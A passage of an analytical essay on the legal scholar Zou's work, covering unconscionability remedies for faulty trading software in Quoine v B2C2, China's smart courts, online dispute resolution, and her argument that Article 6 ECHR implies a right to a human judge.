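The Australian Consumer Law bans unconscionable conduct in trade or commerce. Section 21 can apply to "a system of conduct or pattern of behaviour", even if nobody has identified a particular victim. Unlike the equitable doctrine as courts usually apply it, the section also covers what a business does after the contract begins, such as renewing it automatically at a higher price.

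Cheong and Zou rely on *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The federal government paid a college's fees for its online students, who then owed the government the money. The college removed two checks that had helped protect students from misconduct by its course advisers and from staying enrolled in unsuitable courses. More such enrolments followed, which raised the college's profits. The High Court held that this conduct was unconscionable. Some of the judges inferred the college's intention from the design of its system, an approach that the legal scholar Elise Bant calls "systems intentionality".

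The same reasoning could apply to a company that switches off the checks on its pricing model. A court wouldn't need to find that any executive had meant to overcharge anyone. Cheong and Zou go further and say that the system-of-conduct rule does not require knowledge. The case doesn't quite establish this, because the college knew about the risks when it removed the checks. It would be harder to hold a company liable if it had never thought to install any checks.

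Their second model is section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted in various forms. It lets a court refuse to enforce a contract, or part of one, that was unconscionable when the parties made it. Courts look for unfairness both in the bargaining process, such as hidden terms or a lack of real choice, and in the terms themselves. Many use a "sliding scale", on which strong evidence of one kind makes up for weak evidence of the other. In *Carboni v Arrospide* (1991), a California court considered a loan of $99,000 at 200 per cent interest, about ten times the usual rate. The court found the terms so harsh that it required only slight unfairness in the process.

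This approach suits opaque software because a court can start with the result. A customer who shows that a price was extreme doesn't have to prove how the model arrived at it. But the customer must still show some unfairness in the process, and the section doesn't cover what the company does later.

### Would either remedy have changed the result?

Cheong and Zou don't say whether their remedies would have reversed the outcome in *Quoine*. Neither statute applied in Singapore, but one can test the reasoning on the facts.

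The system-of-conduct rule would probably not have helped Quoine. B2C2 had not removed any safeguards, and Boonen had lowered the fallback price twice before settling on 10 bitcoin. The judges accepted that he had not designed the software to exploit anyone. The poorly controlled system was Quoine's, so the rule would more naturally support a complaint against the exchange, although a forgotten software update looks like carelessness rather than exploitation.

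A better argument under section 21 would be that B2C2 acted unconscionably afterwards, by insisting on keeping a windfall that it knew came from a breakdown. Cheong and Zou come close to making this argument when they connect the section's wide scope with Mance's view that keeping such a benefit can be as unconscionable as helping to bring it about. But the argument depends on a dissent, and a court would have to accept that a professional trader acts unconscionably by enforcing a valid contract.

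The sliding scale offers a slightly better chance. A price of 250 times the market rate is far more extreme than the interest in *Carboni*, and it was extreme from the moment of the trade. The argument is weaker on process. Pulsar and Tomita had no say in the trades because they had borrowed on terms that let Quoine's system act for them, and B2C2 hid nothing and had no power over them. A court that required even modest unfairness by B2C2 would have enforced the trades.

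B2C2 would therefore probably still have won. *Quoine* shows the limits of the doctrine of mistake, but it is a poor test case for Cheong and Zou's proposed remedies, which are mainly for consumers dealing with businesses. When faulty software causes a trade between two professionals, Mance's version of mistake is a more direct solution.

### Is automation a new problem for contract law?

Some scholars doubt that the law needs new remedies. Eliza Mik, who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2022) that existing principles easily accommodate automated contracts. She had earlier called autonomy one of contract law's "non-existent problems". On this view, computers may work faster than people and process more information, but they do so for somebody who has chosen to use them. Zhai, in *Autonomous systems*, also concludes that contracts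 made by AI, including those with unexpected results, don't need a special legal regime.

Mik is persuasive on whether a contract exists. English courts decided decades ago that the owner of a car park makes an offer through a ticket machine, and the driver accepts it by putting in money. The judges in *Quoine* used this reasoning to hold that two programs could form a contract without either side knowing.

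Mik has recognised that mistake is harder to fit into the old rules. In a comment on the trial judgment in *Quoine*, Mik and Kelvin Low wrote that it was unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. They also thought it would be wrong if using an algorithm let someone escape the doctrine of mistake entirely. The Singapore Court of Appeal answered that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not the exact events.

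Mik argues that "operators", the people or companies that choose a program and benefit from it, should bear the risks of using it. Cheong and Zou quote this with approval and reach much the same conclusion about companies that use opaque AI. They disagree with Mik about whether ordinary contract law is enough to make operators bear those risks. It may well not be enough when a model overcharges a customer, because a customer who agrees to a high price is normally bound by it.

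Others would treat software as an agent, like an employee who negotiates for a company. Lauren Henry Scholz takes this approach to algorithms that make important decisions without direct human control. Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant reply that machine-learning systems are complex and adaptive but don't make the kind of autonomous decisions that agency law requires. They also warn that the label could shield businesses from liability for unexpected results. A company is normally bound only by what its agent had actual or apparent authority to do, so an insurer might argue that its model had exceeded its authority by offering a very low premium. If the model is merely a tool, the insurer can't make this argument.

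## Technology in courts and advice to public bodies

In 2019, the year she began writing about smart contracts, Zou founded the Deep Tech Dispute Resolution Lab in Oxford's law faculty to study how technology could help to resolve disputes. She led it with Mark Beer, a visiting fellow at the university's business school. "Deep tech" covers technologies that depend on major scientific or engineering advances. The Law Gazette reported at the launch that the lab would probably study how AI could put litigants on a more equal footing, and perhaps resolve disputes itself.

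### The Oxford lab and Deriskly

By May 2020 the lab had 12 affiliated researchers from fields including law, computer science, economics and philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's *Legal and Technology Industry Leaders Join Deep Tech Dispute Resolution Lab* (2020). Its outside advisers included the general counsel of Vodafone UK and Colin Rule, who had run eBay's system for settling disputes online. Zou's UNSW staff profile puts the lab's external funding at about AU$500,000. Her Tenth Floor Chambers CV mentions projects with the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UK Ministry of Justice and LawtechUK, a government-backed programme that promotes legal technology.

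The lab's output is harder to establish than its size. The University of Oxford's *Deep Tech Dispute Resolution Lab* names one project, on smart contracts, which the law faculty helped to fund. The lab's website also has sections for publications, policy submissions and a project on sustainable development, but its news page is empty. Zou's directorship ended in 2020.

The company she co-founded that year, Deriskly, lasted longer. Its software used machine learning to search a business's emails and social media for signs of a developing dispute, including disputes with employees. The Index Project's *AI-powered analytics for dispute management* presents it as a way for legal teams to find urgent cases without reading whole mailboxes. Its use on employee disputes seems somewhat at odds with an article Zou had published in 2018 on privacy in Chinese workplaces, whose subtitle warns employees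 not to "friend" their employer on WeChat. Software that looks for conflict in staff emails may prompt a manager to deal with a grievance early, but it could also identify the people most likely to complain.

Deriskly seems to have stayed small. LawtechUK lists it with at most ten staff and £157,000 in funding, all of it public. The listing names only Tatiana Botskina as founder, but Zou describes herself on her CV as co-founder and director until 2024. It is unclear whether the company continued after Zou left.

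### China's smart courts

China was already using legal technology on a far larger scale. Its "smart courts" put filing, evidence and hearings online and give judges software to help with their work. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, the Hangzhou Internet Court launched its full online litigation platform in 2017. The Supreme People's Court told all courts in the country to speed up their own plans the same year.

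Zou wrote about this subject in a 2020 article, *Smart Courts in China and the Future of Personal Injury Litigation*. Personal injury claims are an obvious candidate for automation because they are numerous and damages depend largely on facts that software can compare, such as the claimant's age, earnings and injuries. In aims published at about the same time, Zou and Beer's Oxford lab expected court technology to improve access to justice and make courts more efficient, but questioned whether it would respect fairness, transparency and due process.

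Chinese courts have since gone beyond online filing. A University of Oxford overview describes the 206 System and similar platforms, which analyse the facts of criminal cases, check evidence against standard requirements and propose a range of sentences. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court said that AI had a role in every verdict, Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*. That role could be anything from finding similar cases to recommending the result, so the statement is less dramatic than it sounds. A Chinese law professor quoted in the same article was worried about technology companies gaining power at the expense of judges.

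In Shenzhen, 1,173 judges handle more than 700,000 cases a year, or about 600 each. Newsgd reports that the city's AI system helps with filing, document review, hearings and drafting, and has cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. Zheng writes in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that judges there processed 50 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and that dozens of other cities will adopt the system.

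The 50 per cent figure comes from the court and measures output, not the quality of decisions. If the judges worked the same hours, they spent a third less time on each case. Faster drafting may account for most of the reduction, which would be a benefit. But it would be a problem if the judges were also spending less time on the evidence.

Officially, AI only assists judges in Chinese courts. Liu Guixiang, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, warned of bias, opacity and privacy leaks in September 2025 and stressed that humans must make the final decisions, as Yoo (2025) reports in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin Global (2026). These statements make clear that the judge is responsible for a bad judgment,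 but they don't ensure that a judge with 600 cases a year will question the software.

In *Smart courts, smart justice?*, Papagianneas traces the reforms to a belief that automation will make the administration of justice a real science, and therefore fairer. On this view, if two judges would sentence the same person differently, at least one has made an error that software could correct. Zou's later work on human judges starts from a very different idea of what courts are for.

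### Online dispute resolution for small businesses

Zou has also argued for a more modest use of technology in Britain. Her Law Gazette opinion piece, *Online dispute resolution should be part of the engine of recovery*, proposed a simple online platform for small and medium-sized businesses, with the power to enforce judgments. Hiring a lawyer to recover an unpaid £3,000 invoice may cost a supplier more than the debt, and a customer who knows this has little reason to pay.

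Private companies have shown that online systems can handle large numbers of such disputes. Vos (2026), the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, said in a Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, that eBay decides 60 million a year, reportedly 90 per cent of them without human intervention. But eBay's users need their accounts to keep trading, which gives eBay a hold over them that a public platform would lack. Zou was therefore right to insist on enforcement, because without it the supplier would only get a quicker decision that the customer could ignore.

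She returned to business disputes in 2023, when she and three co-authors published an article on supply chains that use blockchain. The University of Exeter publicised it as a warning about a "regulatory gap". A supply chain can involve firms in a dozen countries, which makes it hard to say which court should hear a dispute about an entry in their shared ledger.

### Is there a right to a human judge?

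Zou makes her main argument about courts in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a chapter she wrote for the Cambridge handbook with Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the British law reform charity JUSTICE. They consider AI that would resolve disputes in place of judges, and ask whether people have a right to a human judge. The two also published a parallel version as *AI in the Courtroom* (2025).

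Article 6 applies to criminal charges and to disputes about civil rights and obligations. It entitles people to a fair, public and reasonably prompt hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It doesn't explicitly require the tribunal to be human, and its drafters in 1950 had no reason to consider anything else. The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on an AI judge, so lawyers must rely on cases about human judges.

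A parliament could set up an AI court by statute, so the requirement that a tribunal be "established by law" is not much of an obstacle. It is harder to show that an AI court would be a "tribunal". In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which includes moral integrity as well as technical competence. A model could pass a test of competence, but it is hard to say what moral integrity would mean for it. However, the case concerned irregular appointments to an Icelandic appeal court and did not consider AI judges.

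Critics say that an AI system isn't independent because it remains under the control of the people who built it. Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, replies that independence means freedom from interference in a decision, and that knowledge and data "program" human judges too. This is a fair answer to the complaint about training data, but it doesn't address later changes to the model. A government that wants tougher sentences can't easily replace judges who have security of tenure. If it controlled the model, it could change the results of thousands of cases overnight, perhaps without anyone outside noticing.

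The arguments about impartiality are more evenly balanced. A model has no personal ties to the parties, but it can absorb prejudice from its training data and repeat it in every case. Vos points out that humans are also biased, sometimes unconsciously. Researchers can at least test software for bias by running the same case twice and changing only the defendant's name or ethnicity.

A fair hearing requires the court to examine each side's arguments properly. In *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (2026), Farooqui thinks a machine would struggle to meet this duty, and cites research showing that people care about being heard by someone who listens and understands. A language model can process every page of a file and respond to each point, which an overworked judge may not do. Zou and Lefley's argument largely depends on whether this counts as being heard.

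Courts must also give reasons, so that the losing party can understand the decision and appeal. Paar (2026) argues that AI falls short in giving reasons, finding facts and analysing the law because human and machine intelligence differ in kind. The claim about legal analysis is doubtful, since Vos's colleagues have found that written arguments from people without lawyers are generally better now that AI drafts many of them. The stronger objection is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. But judges can rationalise too, and the European court accepts jury verdicts without reasons, provided there are other safeguards.

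Taken separately, these requirements make an AI judge difficult to justify but don't clearly forbid one. Zou and Lefley look for a stronger objection in human dignity, which they say has received little attention in this debate. The European court has long described dignity as part of the essence of the Convention. Zou and Lefley use it as a principle for interpreting Article 6 and argue that it includes protection from dehumanisation, which a person could suffer if no human heard their case, judged them or felt any empathy for them. On this "thicker" reading, a trial could wrong the person being tried even if it was accurate and well reasoned.

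They conclude that Article 6, read this way, "strongly suggests the need to preserve human judges" as the central figures in deciding cases. Farooqui restates this more firmly, as a finding that Article 6 includes a right to a human judge. He also observes that they offer no step-by-step plan for implementing such a right. In his *Book Review* (2025) of the handbook, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, called the chapter a "creative exposition" and agreed that empathy and compassion are profoundly important to trust in the courts.

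### The case for a better decision

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq would reject the right to a human decision altogether. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he examined the possible justifications for it and found each inadequate. He thinks people should instead have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

This argument has some support in Article 6 itself, which guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. Someone who waits three years for compensation after an accident is not being treated with much dignity, and might gladly accept an accurate answer from a machine in minutes. Huq's view is persuasive for debts and damages, but much less so for prison sentences or the custody of children, where people disagree about what a better decision would be. A court can't show that a model's sentences are better without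 first deciding how much weight to give mercy or deterrence, which is a large part of a judge's job.

Consent might solve part of the problem. Vos believes that an AI can "probably never" be a tribunal under Article 6, but he would allow machine-made decisions if the parties freely agree to them with full information. He expects litigants to start with calculations such as personal injury damages, which Zou wrote about in 2020. Zou and Lefley may find this harder to accept, because people can normally waive a right that protects their own interests, but courts are more reluctant to let them waive their dignity.

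An appeal to a human judge is another possible compromise. The European court has long allowed administrative bodies that don't satisfy Article 6 to decide civil matters, as long as a court with full powers can review the result. It has not given ordinary courts the same freedom. A state might therefore be able to use AI in an agency that handles small claims, with a full right of appeal, even if it could not use the same system in place of a judge in an ordinary court. This would arguably keep human judges central to the process, though poorer claimants might never reach a human judge.

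### When assistance becomes decision

Zou and Lefley's conclusion does not rule out AI that helps a judge. In 2024, for example, a Dutch judge used ChatGPT to estimate the average life of solar panels in a dispute between neighbours. The judge still decided the case, but the estimate affected the damages. Even modest assistance can raise a question under Article 6, because the parties need a chance to challenge such information.

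Vos thinks the hardest problem in the area is where to draw the line between helping a judge decide and making the decision. Legal research tools can now propose the answer to a case as well as find the relevant law. He says that a judge who receives 1,000 recommended decisions will inevitably approve them under pressure of time and money. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes if the parties agree to use it. The software drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it.

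Official guidance mostly relies on the judge's personal responsibility. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, tells them to check an AI tool's output before relying on it and not to enter confidential information into public chatbots. Stricter guidelines that took effect in New South Wales in February 2025 told judges not to use generative AI to formulate their reasons or analyse evidence for a judgment. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems used in courts but, as Vos notes, doesn't ban machines from advising judges.

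Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, come closest to Zou and Lefley's position because they would always guarantee effective access to a human judge. But guidelines don't bind the European court. Vos suggested in his *Keynote Speech* (2025) at Durham University that governments should consider whether to amend the Convention. An amendment would be slow because every member state would have to agree, but it would give litigants firmer protection than an interpretation based on dignity.

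### Advice to governments and companies

Zou has held many advisory posts, though public sources usually describe the body's purpose more clearly than her part in its work. From 2021 to 2023 she sat on the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the UK government's expert body on the trustworthy use of data and AI. In December 2021 the centre published a plan for an "AI assurance" industry, in which independent firms would test AI systems much as auditors check accounts. She also belonged to a working group at UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that drafts model rules of private law. UNIDROIT's 2023 principles recommend that national laws recognise property rights in digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Neither document identifies a specific contribution by Zou.

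Three of her appointments concerned the British courts. The Civil Justice Council's Futures Group was to prepare a roadmap for the administration of justice in 2030, although her CV doesn't mention a finished one. The Senior Data Governance Panel, which she joined in 2023, advises the judiciary and the Ministry of Justice on the use of court data. She is also a member of the LawtechUK Panel, which advises the ministry on legal technology. LawtechUK supports a separate taskforce, chaired by Vos, that published a statement on liability for AI in July 2026. The taskforce concluded that a business would probably be liable under English law if its chatbot gave consumers false information that harmed them.

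Her own views are easier to find in her journalism on women in lawtech. In the Law Gazette, she pointed out that women made up 35 per cent of partners in UK law firms, but only 18.3 per cent of lawtech ventures had at least one female founder. The real gap is probably wider, because a company with one woman among four founders counts towards the 18.3 per cent. In a later article for Startups Magazine, she examined why female lawtech founders struggle to raise money.

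Zou was the UK representative on a G7 taskforce on governance for a digitalised society, which she joined while at Exeter. The university announced in April 2023 that she was advising G7 ministers on new ways to govern "disruptive" technology. She also led the UNSW partnership with AMP on responsible AI.

In 2025 Zou and six co-authors made a submission to the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser. It responded to the commission's interim report on data and digital technology, which had recommended pausing plans for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Katharine Kemp is listed first and Zou third, so the submission is better evidence of a shared position than of Zou's individual views.
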